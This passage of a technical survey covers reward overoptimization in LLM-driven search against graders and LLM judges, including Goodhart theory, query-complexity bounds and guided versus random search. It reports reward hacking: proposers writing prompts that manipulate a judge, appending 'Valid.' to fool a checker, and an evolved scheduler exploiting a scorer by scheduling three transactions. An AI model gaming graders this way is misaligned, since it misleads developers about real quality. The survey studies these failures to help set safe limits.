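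Majka and El-Mhamdi (2025), in *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law*, extended this to Gaussian errors that depend on quality. If *a* is the variance of quality, *b* the variance of the error and *c* their covariance, the real share is (a + c)/(a + b + 2c). They assume that quality varies more than the error does, which keeps the share positive. Without that assumption, the share can be negative. For example, if a = 1, b = 4 and c = −1.5, the share is −0.25, so quality falls by a quarter of a point for each extra point on the proxy. In both cases quality changes linearly with the proxy, so Gaussian errors of this kind can't explain quality that rises and then falls.

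Errors behave very differently when they are *heavy-tailed*, meaning that the chance of an extreme value shrinks more slowly than any exponential function. Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024) proved in *Catastrophic Goodhart* that a model can then reach an arbitrarily high proxy score while staying arbitrarily close to the starting model and producing no better work.

Suppose the chance of an error greater than t is 1/t³, for any t above 1. The average error is then 1.5, and only one answer in a billion has an error above 1,000. If the model changes so that 1% of its answers come from that group, the average proxy score rises by about 15 points, but the KL divergence is only 0.15 nats, because the other 99% of answers are the same as before. With a Gaussian error of the same standard deviation, the same rise would take 150 nats. If the model instead produces answers with errors above a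 million, one in 100,000 is enough for the same rise, and the KL divergence falls to about 0.0003 nats.

If the errors are unrelated to quality, these extreme answers are of average quality, so the true score hasn't changed. The same happens when a program accepts only answers above some very high proxy score, because most of those answers have huge errors and their average quality returns to that of the starting model. Kwa and colleagues call this *catastrophic Goodhart*. A KL penalty can't rule it out, but their proof shows only that such a model exists, and training might never produce it.

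"Catastrophic Goodhart" tested two open reward models for heavy tails and found that their scores were mostly consistent with light ones. In a search for text with extremely high scores, the best string scored 2.2, compared with 0.3 for ordinary answers. That string was so improbable that producing it 1% of the time would require a KL divergence of about 13 nats from the original model. A judge that marks out of ten can't have heavy-tailed errors, because no error can exceed ten points.

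The news site's judge marks out of ten, however, and the quality of its published summaries still collapses, because its large errors all fall on poor summaries. Kwa and colleagues think a similar link between error and quality explains the decline that Gao and colleagues measured. They give an example with no heavy tails and a grader that is right on average at every level of quality. Quality has a standard deviation of 1. The grader is exact for very good and very bad answers, but its errors have a standard deviation of 2 for answers within one standard deviation of average quality. The highest proxy scores then nearly always go to mediocre answers that the grader happens to overrate, so the true score ends up back at the average.

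If the errors are both heavy-tailed and larger for worse answers, the true score can fall towards its minimum as the proxy score rises, as in a case Majka and El-Mhamdi describe. *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment* (El-Mhamdi and Hoang, 2024) calls this the strong form of Goodhart's law, in which too much optimization is harmful rather than merely useless, as it is in the weak form.

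Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, list four possible curves for the true score under best-of-n: a steady rise, a rise followed by a fall, a fall followed by a rise, and a steady fall. Their theorem that the curve can turn at most once is too strong as stated. Suppose that the only good answers are those between the top 10% and the top 0.1% by proxy score, and those in the top one in a million. If good answers count as 1 and all others as 0, the average true score is about 0.90 for 100 draws, 0.10 for 100,000 and nearly 1 for 100 million, so the curve turns more than once. A developer who sees the true score rising or falling therefore can't assume that the trend will continue with more draws.

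### What carries over to LLM optimizers

No one seems to have fitted a law of this kind for LLM optimizers such as GEPA or AlphaEvolve. One obstacle is that KL divergence is hard to use for them.

A developer can measure how far an edited prompt shifts a model's outputs by generating answers with the new prompt and comparing how likely the model was to write each one under the new and old prompts. This requires access to the model's probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide. The size of the edit isn't a reliable measure of this distance, because a short edit can change every output. Wahi derives a limit on how far the gap between the scores can widen at a given distance, but if both scores run from 0 to 1 and start out equal, that limit is uninformative beyond half a nat.

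KL divergence can fail completely as a measure of optimization for an evolved program. A deterministic program always gives the same output for the same input, so if the new program ever gives a different output from the old one, the KL divergence between them is infinite. This is true whether the change is a better algorithm, an exploit or a difference in the last decimal place. Another possible measure is how likely the proposer was to write the final program at the start, but nobody can calculate that after hundreds of edits, each based on earlier scores.

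The best-of-n formula assumes independent draws from a fixed model, so using the number of queries as n doesn't work for a proposer that learns from earlier scores. The data term is also hard to apply because it depends on M, the number of comparisons a grader learned from. M is known for the graders in these experiments, but it has no obvious value for a general-purpose LLM following a written scoring guide.

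The proxy score itself may be a more practical measure of optimization, and every LLM optimizer records it. Gao and colleagues found that best-of-n and reinforcement learning looked similar when they plotted the true score against the proxy score. A developer could make the same plot for GEPA by measuring the true score of each prompt it accepted during a run. Nobody has yet shown that LLM optimizers would follow the same curve.

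How a grader's errors relate to quality matters for any kind of search, because this relationship is a property of the grader. Most of the exploits in earlier sections raise the scores of bad answers more than those of good ones, so quality is more likely to collapse than to level off harmlessly. In Biddulph and Carroll's Word Chain environment, for example, writing "Valid." after every link can only help a chain that the judge would otherwise have marked down.

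The finding that larger models did not overoptimize more is probably the least safe to apply. Gao and colleagues say that their models couldn't deliberately manipulate a grader, and that their laws may break down for models that can. The proposers in Biddulph and Carroll's experiments were frontier models, and some wrote prompts that deliberately manipulated the grader when they were told to look for hacks.

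## Is the search bound to find a blind spot?

Some searches never find a flaw to exploit. Without the instruction to look for hacks, most of Biddulph and Carroll's runs in Targeted Sycophancy and Word Chain used up their 1,000 scored answers without reaching a high hacking rate. They might have reached one with more queries. Convergence proofs suggest that a long enough search will always succeed, while results from derivative-free optimization suggest that it could need an enormous number of queries. Both are weaker than they sound when applied to an LLM judge.

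### The chance of a hit

Suppose each proposal lands in a blind spot with probability *h*, independently of the others. The chance that *T* proposals all miss is (1 − h)^T, so the chance of at least one hit is

1 − (1 − h)^T.

The table shows this for h = 0.0001, or one proposal in 10,000.

| Proposals | Chance of at least one hit |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 10,000 | 63% |
| 30,000 | 95% |
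| 100,000 | 99.995% |

For any small h, a 95% chance takes about 3/h proposals, because (1 − h)^T is close to e^(−hT), and e^(−3) is about 0.05.

At the start of a search, h is the total chance that a proposal hits one of the grader's blind spots, so rare flaws add up. A hundred separate blind spots, each with a one-in-a-million chance of being hit by a given proposal, also give h = 0.0001.

In a prompt search, T can be much smaller than the number of queries. If the exploit has to come from the proposer, T is the number of prompts the proposer writes, and GEPA's proposer made only 17 to 92 calls per run in Agrawal and colleagues' experiments. If h = 0.0001, the chance of a hit in 92 calls is less than 1%. If h = 0.01, which is plausible for a frontier model that knows how LLM judges fail, the chance is 60%.

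In a real search, h also changes over time. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* (2026) points out that what the model writes depends on its training, the candidates it reads and their scores. If h falls fast enough, the search may never find the blind spot. For example, if h starts at 0.0001 and falls by 0.1% with each proposal, the hit probabilities of all future proposals add up to 0.1, and the probability of ever getting a hit is 9.5%.

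There is some evidence that LLMs stop exploring. Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026), in *Mutation Without Variation*, had language models rewrite small programs 300 times in a row, accepting every valid rewrite and giving no scores. In 87% of these chains, more than 93% of the rewrites returned to a program structure that had already appeared. A classical method that replaces random parts of the program did not show comparable repetition. Scores and a varied population could counteract this tendency, but an LLM optimizer left running won't necessarily try everything eventually.

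### A convergence proof for LLM optimizers

*On the Convergence of Large Language Model Optimizer for Black-Box Network Management* (Lee, Zhou and colleagues, 2025) sets out to prove that an LLM optimizer finds the best possible candidate. The optimizer adjusts wireless networks, for example by setting the power of three transmitters. The prompt lists five earlier settings with their measured performance, and the model proposes five new ones. It writes each power level as a whole number from 0 to 999, so three transmitters have a billion possible settings, and there are at most 10^45 possible lists of five.

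The next list depends only on the current list and chance. A process like this with a limited number of possible states is a *finite-state Markov chain*. Lee and colleagues compared two rules for updating the list. One keeps the best five of the old and new settings, and the other keeps the newest five, regardless of how good they are.

Their theorem states that with the keep-best rule, the probability of having an optimal setting on the list approaches 1 as the number of rounds grows. In outline, the argument goes as follows:

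1. Once an optimal setting is on the list, only another optimal setting can replace it.
2. From any list without an optimal setting, the model has a positive probability of writing one in the next round.
3. Because the number of possible lists is finite, one of these probabilities is the smallest. If it is δ, the chance of still having no optimal setting after *t* rounds is at most (1 − δ)^t, which approaches zero.

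The last step is the same calculation as before, with δ in place of h. Under the keep-newest rule, the first step fails because the model can follow a good list with a worse one. If every list can follow every other, the process keeps returning to lists without an optimal setting, and the probability settles below 1.

In simulations with GPT-3.5-Turbo, the keep-best rule did better than two standard black-box methods, a genetic algorithm and Bayesian optimization, with the same number of evaluations. The keep-newest rule did worse than random guessing.

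### What the proof leaves open

The second step requires a positive probability of reaching an optimum from every list. A language model assigns some probability to every token, but many sampling settings cut off the unlikely ones. Top-K sampling, for example, sets the probability of all but the K most likely tokens to zero. Lee and colleagues include this cut-off in their formulas and assume that it keeps the tokens for numbers. But the proof requires it to keep the right digit at each position, whatever examples are in the prompt.

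For the keep-newest rule, they say in their appendix only that the probabilities are "generally positive". For the keep-best rule, they infer a chance of reaching the optimum from the fact that the list never gets worse. This doesn't follow, since a list that never gets worse can stay the same forever. If the model only makes small changes to the best setting so far, the search can get stuck on a setting that is better than its neighbours but not the best overall.

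A sampling cut-off could make a particular exploit unreachable in the same way. It would be a poor safeguard, though, because most exploits can be worded in many ways, and a phrase that is too unlikely to be sampled after one prompt may be likely enough after another.

Even where the theorem holds, it doesn't show that the LLM contributes anything. A program that picks settings at random and keeps the best one will also eventually find the optimum with probability 1. With a billion settings and a single optimum, it would need about three billion picks for a 95% chance of finding it.

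The two rules also differ less than they appear to. Lee and colleagues' algorithm stores the best setting separately and returns it at the end. If every list can follow every other, the keep-newest search will eventually visit an optimal setting, and the program will have saved it. The same is true of an exploit. Removing old high-scoring answers from the proposer's prompt may slow the search, but if the loop saves its highest-scoring answer, finding the exploit once is enough.

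A guarantee about the limit also can't be used to set a search budget. Lee and colleagues derive a rate, which holds exactly for a particular choice of starting probabilities. With *L* copies of the same model working in parallel, the gap to the best performance is multiplied by λ^L each round. Here λ is the model's highest probability, over all lists, of failing to improve in a single round, which nobody knows before running the search.

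For the small model Falcon3-7B, the measured gap shrank by about 1.3% per round with one copy, so it took about 53 rounds to halve. With five copies it took about 11 rounds, but each round tried five times as many settings. Halving the gap took about 264 evaluations with one copy and 279 with five, so the extra copies saved time but not queries. A limit on rounds would protect a grader much less than a limit on queries, because someone can run more copies.

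Instructions can affect the search from the first proposal. In another experiment, three users had to share a fixed amount of power. When the prompt stated the limit, the models almost never exceeded it. When the program only returned a score of −1,000 for exceeding it, the violations were large at first and took about 30 rounds to become negligible. A proposer that follows instructions may therefore avoid a known exploit much sooner if the prompt forbids it than if the grader only penalizes it.

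Finally, the theorem is about the highest proxy score, which need not belong to a blind spot. The news site's judge never gives an honest summary a ten, so the search for the best score ends in the blind spot. Suppose instead that one proposal in 100 gets a ten it deserves and one in 10,000 gets a ten it doesn't. A search that stops at the first ten will stop at a deserved one 99% of the time. A search can also use its whole budget in a blind spot that scores nine, even though the theorem guarantees that it would eventually reach an honest ten.

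### How many queries an optimum can take

Derivative-free optimization theory provides *lower bounds* on the number of queries a search needs. Any search method that makes fewer queries than the bound will fail on some function in a given class. The candidates are usually lists of *d* numbers, such as the quantities in a recipe, where *d* is the *dimension*. The theorems are about minimizing a function, but they apply equally to maximizing a score.

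Most of them assume that the function is *convex*, or bowl-shaped, so the search can't get stuck in a local dip. A *strongly convex* function also curves upwards at some minimum rate everywhere, and the slope of a *smooth* function changes gradually. These conditions help the search, but it is still difficult because each query returns one number, while the gradient would show the slope in all d directions at once.

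In *Query Complexity of Derivative-Free Optimization* (2012), Jamieson, Nowak and Recht studied noisy evaluations of smooth, strongly convex functions of d variables. After T queries, the average error is at least proportional to √(d/T) in the worst case. Halving the error can therefore take four times as many queries, whereas a method that uses noisy gradients needs only twice as many.

Shamir (2012), in *On the Complexity of Bandit and Derivative-Free Stochastic Convex Optimization*, proved a stronger dependence on dimension. For the same kind of function, the error can be at least

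0.004 × min(1, √(d²/T)).

With 1,000 dimensions, an error of 0.001 can thus require at least 16 million queries, and with 2,000 dimensions at least 64 million. For quadratic functions, which are even simpler, the lower bound on the error after T queries is 0.01 × min(1, d²/T). Halving the error then takes only twice as many queries, but the number still grows with the square of the dimension. *Minimax Oracle Call Complexity, Rounds and Admissible Noise in Zeroth-Order Optimization* (2026) finds that, for strongly convex functions with noisy values, additional smoothness reduces the number of queries needed for high accuracy but does not remove the factor of d².

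Until this year, it was unclear how much of this difficulty came from the noise. In July 2026, *Closing the Oracle-Complexity Gap in Derivative-Free Convex Optimization* (Kerger, 2026) showed that exact values can also require nearly d² queries. OpenAI's GPT 5.6 Sol Pro found the proof, and the proof checker Lean verified it. The result covers deterministic methods, which make no random choices. The same month, *Near-Optimal Lower Bounds for Randomized Algorithms in Exact Value Zeroth-Order Convex Optimization* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proved a bound that also covers randomized methods. In October, *Lower Bounds For Gradient-Free Convex Optimization And Convex-Concave Saddle-Point Problems* (Dorn, Dvinskikh and colleagues, 2026) addressed smooth convex functions, and *On Global Joint Lower Bounds in Zeroth-Order Nonconvex Optimization* (2026) addressed smooth functions that need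 not be convex.

In the table, *ε* is the permitted error. "Limited slope" means the function can't change faster than a fixed rate. *L* limits how quickly the slope changes, and *R* is the radius of a ball that contains a minimum. The last column leaves out constant factors except the 4,096.

| Result | Functions | Methods covered | Target | Queries needed in the worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|
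| Kerger | convex, limited slope, on a ball | deterministic | within a small multiple of 1/√d of the minimum | d²/log d |
| Zhang and colleagues | convex, limited slope, on a ball | all | within ε of the minimum | d × min(d, 1/ε²), divided by a logarithm |
| Dorn and colleagues | convex and smooth | all | within ε of the minimum, for ε up to LR²/32 | d × min(d, √(LR²/ε))/4,096 |
| *On Global Joint Lower Bounds* | smooth, limited slope, not necessarily convex | all | a point where the slope is at most ε | d/ε², if d is large enough |

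Zhang and colleagues' hard functions show why a search learns so little even from exact values. Each function is the maximum of *k* hidden linear functions with random directions, and a query returns only the value of the highest one at that point. To get close to the minimum, the search must move against the sum of all *k* directions. Each query improves its estimate of that sum only slightly, so it needs roughly *d* × *k* queries, up to a logarithmic factor.

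The constants matter to anyone relying on these bounds to protect a grader. With 1,000 dimensions, Dorn and colleagues' product formula gives at most 245 queries, and a separate bound in the same theorem, 5d/16, gives 313. Kerger's proof works for an error of 10⁻⁷/√d, which is one part in a billion for 10,000 dimensions. Raising a judge's score from seven to ten requires far less accuracy than that.

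### From dimensions to text

Text has no fixed dimension, because a prompt can be any length and its words don't lie along numerical axes. One could count the possible prompts instead. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, there are 10^500 prompts of 100 tokens, and specifying one takes about 1,661 yes-or-no variables. Kerger also proved that adding *n* yes-or-no variables to a convex problem can multiply the number of queries by 2^n. Taken literally, this would mean that no search could find even a short prompt.

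In Kerger's worst case, the value of one combination of yes-or-no choices reveals almost nothing about the others, so the search has to examine nearly all of them. Real prompts are easier to search because similar instructions often have similar effects, and the proposer starts with a lot of information about which ones are worth trying. Yang and colleagues' OPRO, for example, improved a prompt by almost 18 points after about 50 attempts.

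Scores for text aren't convex, but that doesn't guarantee that the search is harder than these theorems suggest. Although the lower bounds also apply to any larger class of functions that includes the convex ones, they show only that the class contains some hard functions, and a developer can't know whether a particular judge is one of them.

Even in numerical problems, the number of dimensions can greatly overstate the difficulty. Peng, Tang and Jia (2026), in *Lower Bounds for Smooth Nonconvex Zeroth-Order Optimization*, use a number *E* to measure a function's total upward curvature across all directions. *E* is small when strong curvature is limited to a few directions. They show that a simple random search finds a nearly flat point within 12*EA* + 26*A* + 3 queries, where *A* grows with the required accuracy. With *E* = 10 and *A* = 100, that is 14,603 queries, whether the function has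 a million dimensions or a billion. A nearly flat point may still be far from the optimum.

The lower bounds also measure how much search it takes to get close to the optimum, while an exploit only has to score higher than the honest answers. The probability that T proposals find a blind spot, 1 − (1 − h)^T, has no dimension term. If one proposal in 100 lands in a blind spot (h = 0.01), 300 proposals will find one with 95% probability, no matter how hard it is to find the highest score the judge could give.

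### Comparisons and pass marks

A judge might make the search harder by revealing less, for example by reporting only which of two answers is better, without scores. *Acceleration Exists! Optimization Problems When Oracle Can Only Compare Objective Function Values* (2024) calls this kind of feedback an *order oracle*.

Giving a search only comparisons instead of scores limits it less than one might expect. Jamieson and colleagues considered comparisons that are more reliable when the two values are further apart, as when someone compares two noisy scores. For strongly convex, smooth functions, the error then falls as 1/√T, where T is the number of queries, which is the same rate as with noisy scores. If each comparison is right with a fixed probability above one half, however close the values are, the error can fall much faster. Karabag, Neary and Topcu (2021), in *Smooth Convex Optimization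 using Sub-Zeroth-Order Oracles*, also show that comparisons are enough to minimize smooth convex functions with a number of queries that grows only polynomially with the dimension.

Jamieson and colleagues' algorithm picks one of the d numbers at random and looks for its best value while holding the others fixed, then picks another number and does the same. Each search compares points that differ only in the chosen number. Each round of comparisons halves the range where the best value can be, so ten rounds shrink it about a thousandfold. When the comparisons are noisy, the algorithm repeats each one until the result is very likely to be correct.

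A fixed pass mark can hide far more from the search. Until something passes, the search can use its prior knowledge and what it has already tried, but the grader's replies give it no direction, because two graders with completely different blind spots would return the same sequence of failures.

The number of guesses needed to find a number between 1 and 1,000,000 depends on the feedback. If the feedback shows only whether a guess is exactly right, it takes about 500,000 guesses on average. If it shows which of two guesses is closer, 20 comparisons are enough, because each one can rule out half of the remaining numbers.

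Counting the possible replies leads to the same conclusion. A thousand pass-or-fail replies can form 2^1000 sequences, but only 1,001 of them contain at most one pass. A search that nearly always fails can therefore get only about ten bits of information from a thousand replies. Peng and colleagues note that this argument works only when each reply carries a limited number of bits, since an exact real number can encode any amount of information.

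The advantage of a pass mark disappears if the grader also gives reasons, or if the search can average the grader's verdicts over many tasks. It also shrinks once an answer passes, because the search can then remove parts of that answer one at a time to see which ones affect the verdict.

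## How much faster is guided search than random sampling?

Best-of-n draws each sample independently, so earlier attempts don't improve later ones. LLM optimizers such as GEPA and AlphaEvolve build on candidates that have already scored well. In *Genetic Algorithms with Optimization Guided Operators*, Brandenberger, Doron-Arad and Mossel (2026) calculate how much difference this can make in a simple mathematical model.

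### Three rates of growth

In the model, a candidate is nothing more than its score. The search can make a new one in three ways, and *Z* stands for a fresh random number from a Gaussian distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1:

- *Generation* starts from scratch and gives a score of Z.
- *Mutation* edits a candidate with score x and gives μx + σZ.
- *Recombination* merges candidates with scores x and y and gives λ₁x + λ₂y + τZ.

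A score of 0 is an average fresh attempt, and a score of 3 is three standard deviations better. The parameter *μ* is the share of a candidate's lead over the average that remains, on average, after an edit. If μ is 0.9, edits of a candidate that scores 3 will score 2.7 on average. The parameter *σ* measures how much the scores of edited candidates vary. For recombination, λ₁ + λ₂ corresponds to μ, and *τ* corresponds to σ.

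The growth rate depends on one number:

α = min(1, (1 − μ)/σ, (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)/τ)

With the best possible strategy, the expected top score after *n* queries is

- about √(2 ln n)/α if α is positive,
- proportional to n if α is zero,
- exponential in n if α is negative.

Independent sampling alone gives a best score of about √(2 ln n). Edits that shrink scores towards the average (μ below 1) can beat sampling only by a constant factor. The best score grows linearly if edits preserve the parent's score on average (μ = 1), and exponentially if they amplify it (μ above 1).

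The table shows the expected top score for σ = 0.2 when the search uses only generation and mutation. The last three rows come from simple strategies, so a more sophisticated one could reach a higher score.

| Search | After 1,000 queries | After 1,000,000 queries |
|---|---|---|
| Independent sampling | 3.2 | 4.9 |
| Edits that shrink scores (μ = 0.9) | 4.2 | 8.1 |
| Edits that preserve scores (μ = 1) | 56 | 56,000 |
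| Edits that amplify scores (μ = 1.01) | 12,000 | a number with over 4,300 digits |

The formulas give somewhat higher values for the first two rows (3.7 and 5.3 for sampling, 7.4 and 10.5 for μ = 0.9) because they are accurate only for very large n.

The proof for shrinking edits considers the first time the search passes some score *u*. Until then, every candidate scores at most u, so an edit averages at most μu. To pass u, an edit therefore needs a Z of at least (1 − μ)u/σ, a fresh draw needs at least u, and a merger needs at least (1 − λ₁ − λ₂)u/τ. By the definition of α, each of these is at least αu, and a Z that large has probability at most e^(−α²u²/2). The chance that any of n queries succeeds is at most n times that, which becomes negligible once u is well above √(2 ln n)/α. To show that a search can reach about √(2 ln n)/α, Brandenberger and colleagues split the climb into about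 ln n small steps and divide the queries equally among them.

When μ = 1, gains from lucky edits add up because each edit starts from the full score of the last one. The proof uses a search that edits the current candidate twice and keeps the better result. The larger of two standard Gaussian draws averages 1/√π, or about 0.56, so each pair of queries adds about 0.56σ, whatever the current score. Most LLM optimizers also keep the parent when the edit is worse. With one edit at a time, this gains about 0.40σ per query instead of 0.28σ. When μ is above 1, the expected score grows even without selection, because the search starts from a candidate with a positive expected score and each edit multiplies that expectation by μ.

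### Query limits based on best-of-n

A query limit based on a best-of-n experiment can be far too generous for an optimizer that improves on its own best candidate. This is an inference from Brandenberger and colleagues' theorem, as they don't discuss graders. Suppose a developer tests a judge with best-of-n, finds that the winners of 1,000 draws are still good, and therefore allows any optimizer 1,000 queries. Those winners score 3.2 on average. With μ = 1 and σ = 0.2, the pairwise search reaches that score in about 60 queries. After about 90, it passes the average score for the best of a million draws, and it still has more than 900 queries left.

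The theorem is only about the score that the search optimizes. It does not distinguish real improvements from exploits, so the score could rise quickly because of real improvements.

Real scores can't grow forever either. If ordinary summaries average seven out of ten with a standard deviation of one, scores can rise by at most three standard deviations, which the same search would reach in under 60 queries. μ is also unlikely to stay constant, because a good candidate is harder to improve than a poor one. *Relay, Don't Route* (2026) followed LLM-driven searches for 100 generations and found a median of only seven improvements to the best score per run, most of them early. In terms of the model, an LLM search may start with edits that preserve or amplify scores and end with edits that mostly lower them.

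### Why a small pool can stall

The linear climb needs to store only one candidate. Brandenberger and colleagues also constructed a problem in which a search with a small memory needs exponentially more queries.

The search has to find a secret string of ones and zeros, where *n* is now the string's length. Each fresh candidate is a clue, made up of a random set of positions and whether the secret has an odd or even number of ones in them. Merging two clues produces a third, covering the positions that appear in exactly one of the two. A clue scores 1 if its positions are exactly those where the secret has ones, and 0 otherwise.

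For an *n*-bit string, a search that can keep *w* clues at a time needs on the order of w + 2^(n−w) queries to have a two-thirds chance of success. The *w* clues can combine into at most 2^w of the 2^n possible selections, so each new clue has at most a 2^(w−n) chance of making the target reachable. For a 30-bit string, ignoring constant factors, the search needs about 30 queries if it can keep 30 clues, about 1,000 if it can keep 20, and about a million if it can keep 10.

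A small pool stalls because all the useful clues score 0 until the very end, so the search can't tell which ones to keep and loses information whenever it drops one. Taking notes doesn't help much, because a search with less than about n²/40 bits of memory, in any form, has an exponentially small chance of success even after exponentially many queries. Splitting the population into islands doesn't help much either, since in a version with two islands the search has to keep a large set of clues from each.

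A grader could have a blind spot like this, such as one that appears only when an output combines several features that don't raise the score individually. A prompt search with four candidates in its pool might never find the combination. But the problem is a constructed worst case with random clues. An LLM that already knows the trick can write all its parts at once.

### Guided search against sampling in practice

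In real experiments, keeping just one candidate often works well. In *Hill Sampling for Test-Time Scaling*, Beck, Ogren and Kobren (2026) had an LLM write 64 or 512 edits of the best program so far, kept the winner and repeated. They compared this with editing the original program every time, using the same number of LLM answers. Building on the winner gave better results at packing circles into a square and on a problem of Erdős about overlapping functions, but made no clear difference on a third problem about sets of numbers. It found a better circle packing than AlphaEvolve's after about 7,200 answers. The method did not need an archive of old programs or devices for encouraging variety.

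Yang and Shi (2026) found a much larger advantage in *Lineage Is Memory*, where they ran 1,750 short searches over prompts and small programs. Half of the experiment compared searches that edited the best candidate so far with searches that returned to the original each time. Each search scored at most 8 prompts or 12 programs. Editing the best candidate raised accuracy on fresh examples by an average of 23.8 percentage points across seven tasks.

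In another of Yang and Shi's tasks, the model had to sort bank customers' questions into 12 categories whose names appeared only in the feedback. The proposer received four failures per round and was told to copy facts from the feedback into the prompt. The search that always returned to the original prompt kept only the four names from the first round and reached 31.7%. The search that built on its best prompt fixed those four failures, received new ones in the next round, and reached 85.6%. Yang and Shi designed most of their tasks so that the rules had to come from feedback, which favours a search that accumulates them. But an optimizer could collect a judge's preferences in the same way, a few per round.

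Guided search has a much smaller advantage in longer searches when the comparison accounts for the compute each method uses. *LLM Evolutionary Search Strategies Should be Compared by Tokens* (Oved, Pony and colleagues, 2026) replayed 600 runs of three evolutionary systems on five problems and compared them with up to 8,000 independent programs per problem. An evolutionary proposal used about six times as many tokens as an independent sample, because the proposer has to read earlier programs. With equal tokens, evolution won by 5% or less in 12 of the 15 combinations of system and problem. It won by 23% to 28% in the other three, all on the Heilbronn problem, where the goal is to place points so that the smallest triangle formed by any three of them is as large as possible. Similarly, in *Simple Baselines are Competitive with Code Evolution* (2026), independent sampling or a simple sequential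 method matched or beat a purpose-built system in every setting tested.

A grader's query limit applies to candidates, not tokens. With equal numbers of candidates, evolution scored 31% to 33% higher than independent sampling on the Heilbronn problem in Oved and colleagues' data, and at most 6% higher on the other problems. But a small difference in score can correspond to a very large difference in queries. Doubling the number of independent samples raised the best Heilbronn score by only 1.37%. If each further doubling raised it by the same percentage, sampling would need about 15 doublings, or more than 30,000 times as many samples, to close a 23% gap.

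Oved and colleagues initially found by far the largest lead on a problem about scheduling 300 database transactions, where the evolutionary system AdaEvolve scored five times as high as the best independent sample. When they checked the winning program, they found that it scheduled only three transactions, which the scoring program had accepted. Once they required complete schedules, the lead shrank to 2%.

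This is the clearest available case of guided search finding a scorer's blind spot faster than sampling. Thousands of independent samples had not produced an exploit that raised the score as much, while AdaEvolve found it early and then kept copying it. In the worst run, the 69 best distinct programs all used it. In all 40 runs of another system, EvoX, the winner was a complete schedule, so a search with the same scorer and model won't necessarily find the exploit. The scorer here was an ordinary program, and nobody seems to have made the same comparison with an LLM judge.

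### Greedy search

LLMs tend to search close to the best candidate they have seen. In *Prior Knowledge or Search?*, Redko, Ivanova and colleagues (2026) tested this with numerical functions whose formulas the models couldn't see. At each of 50 steps, a model read all its earlier guesses and their errors and proposed a new one. The researchers compared three open models with CMA-ES, a classical method that samples points from a Gaussian distribution and adjusts its position and shape after each batch.

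In the table, coverage is roughly the share of the search area that the guesses spanned. Straightness is the distance from the first guess to the last, divided by the length of the path between them. It is 1 for a straight line and about 0.14 for a random walk. All figures are averages over the three models.

| Problems | Won by LLM | Won by CMA-ES | Coverage (LLM / CMA-ES) | Straightness (LLM / CMA-ES) |
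|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 functions with many low points | 82 | 18 | 35% / 45% | 0.62 / 0.16 |
| 100 physical systems | 40 | 60 | 22% / 71% | 0.68 / 0.17 |
| 48 standard tests, two variables | 26 | 22 | 26% / 37% | 0.66 / 0.18 |
| 48 standard tests, five variables | 13 | 35 | 20% / 41% | 0.53 / 0.11 |

The LLMs moved in nearly straight lines, which worked well when there were many low points, because almost any direction led to one, but badly for the physical systems, where the best values were isolated. More guesses didn't help. On the five-variable tests, DeepSeek-V3.2 beat CMA-ES in 12 of 48 cases when each had 50 guesses, and in only 5 when each had 100.

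Redko and colleagues also gave the models ten random points with their errors and asked for five more. The next guess was always closer to the best of the ten than to the most recent one. This was still true when the prompt asked for Bayesian optimization, a method that deliberately tries little-explored regions.

Staying close to good candidates can work well. *What Makes an LLM a Good Optimizer?* compared 15 models on eight tasks and found that the best optimizers made frequent small improvements within a shrinking region. The novelty of a model's candidates did not predict its final score. How often a model improved on the best score so far explained about twice as much of the variation in results as its ability to solve the task without a search. A developer therefore can't judge how strongly a proposer will optimize against a grader just from the proposer's ability at the task.

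Some of the narrowness has nothing to do with scores. Gurkan and colleagues ran chains of rewrites without scoring, and these typically visited about 10 different program structures in 300 steps, compared with 143 for random mutation. Many chains ended up alternating between two programs. The number of structures varied greatly with the wording of the request, from an average of 1.7 per chain for "a small mutation" to 140 for "exploratory modifications". Models also explored more with reasoning switched on.

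### Familiar and unfamiliar problems

An LLM's first guesses come from its training, so how quickly it searches depends on how well that training fits the problem. Redko and colleagues had models improve programs for graphics chips over five rounds of feedback, in the widely used language CUDA and in the much rarer TVM IR. On one set of problems, DeepSeek-V4-Pro's share of working programs rose from 43% to 73% in CUDA and fell from 44% to 35% in TVM IR. The two versions of the task also differed in ways other than language, so familiarity may not fully explain the gap.

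The models also did poorly on unusual input sizes. They kept choosing the same few settings regardless of the size specified in the prompt, and for small inputs a classical tuning program produced faster code than they did in 65% to 71% of cases.

*Understanding Large Language Models as Numerical Optimizers* (Guo and Bereyhi, 2026) found a similar difference when models had to write out a solution as a list of numbers. Given up to five attempts with feedback, Gemini 3 Flash Preview gave a valid answer more than 90% of the time when dividing power among 200 radio channels, a textbook problem with a known method. On a less standard problem, finding the nearest point that satisfies a set of constraints, its success rate fell from 93% with 30 variables to 13% with 60, also with five attempts. Its valid answers to the second problem were usually optimal too. The model used the right approach but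 failed at the arithmetic. An exploit written in English doesn't need such precision, so this weakness does very little to protect a judge.

Guided search should be much faster than random sampling at exploiting the known weaknesses of LLM judges, such as their susceptibility to confident assurances and stock phrases. A proposer that has read about these weaknesses can target them from the start and strengthen the exploit one edit at a time. Guided search could be slower than random sampling when a flaw depends on an odd trigger far from ordinary answers, because an LLM searches narrowly and would have neither a good first guess nor gradual score improvements to follow. This fits the contrast that Biddulph and Carroll found between the visible hints in Hinted MMLU and the less obvious exploit in Word Chain.

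Relying on that narrowness for protection would be risky, because it is a property of the whole search system and is easy to change. Gurkan and colleagues found that a differently worded prompt can widen the search, and a second optimizer can too. Redko and colleagues also tested Centaur, a hybrid in which CMA-ES proposes points and an LLM can override them. On the five-variable tests, Centaur beat the LLM alone in 38 of 48 cases.

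## Can a safe amount of optimization be calculated in advance?

Gao and colleagues' fitted curves show where quality peaks, but only after someone has measured the true score during the search. A limit that a developer could set before the search starts would be more useful. Aouad and colleagues' formula gives an upper limit on the improvement that a grader's training data can support, but it doesn't show when a search begins to do harm. Other theories set limits in advance, based on the rate of harm among ordinary outputs, the size of the test set, or how much information the proxy score carries about the true score.

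### Choosing at random from the top

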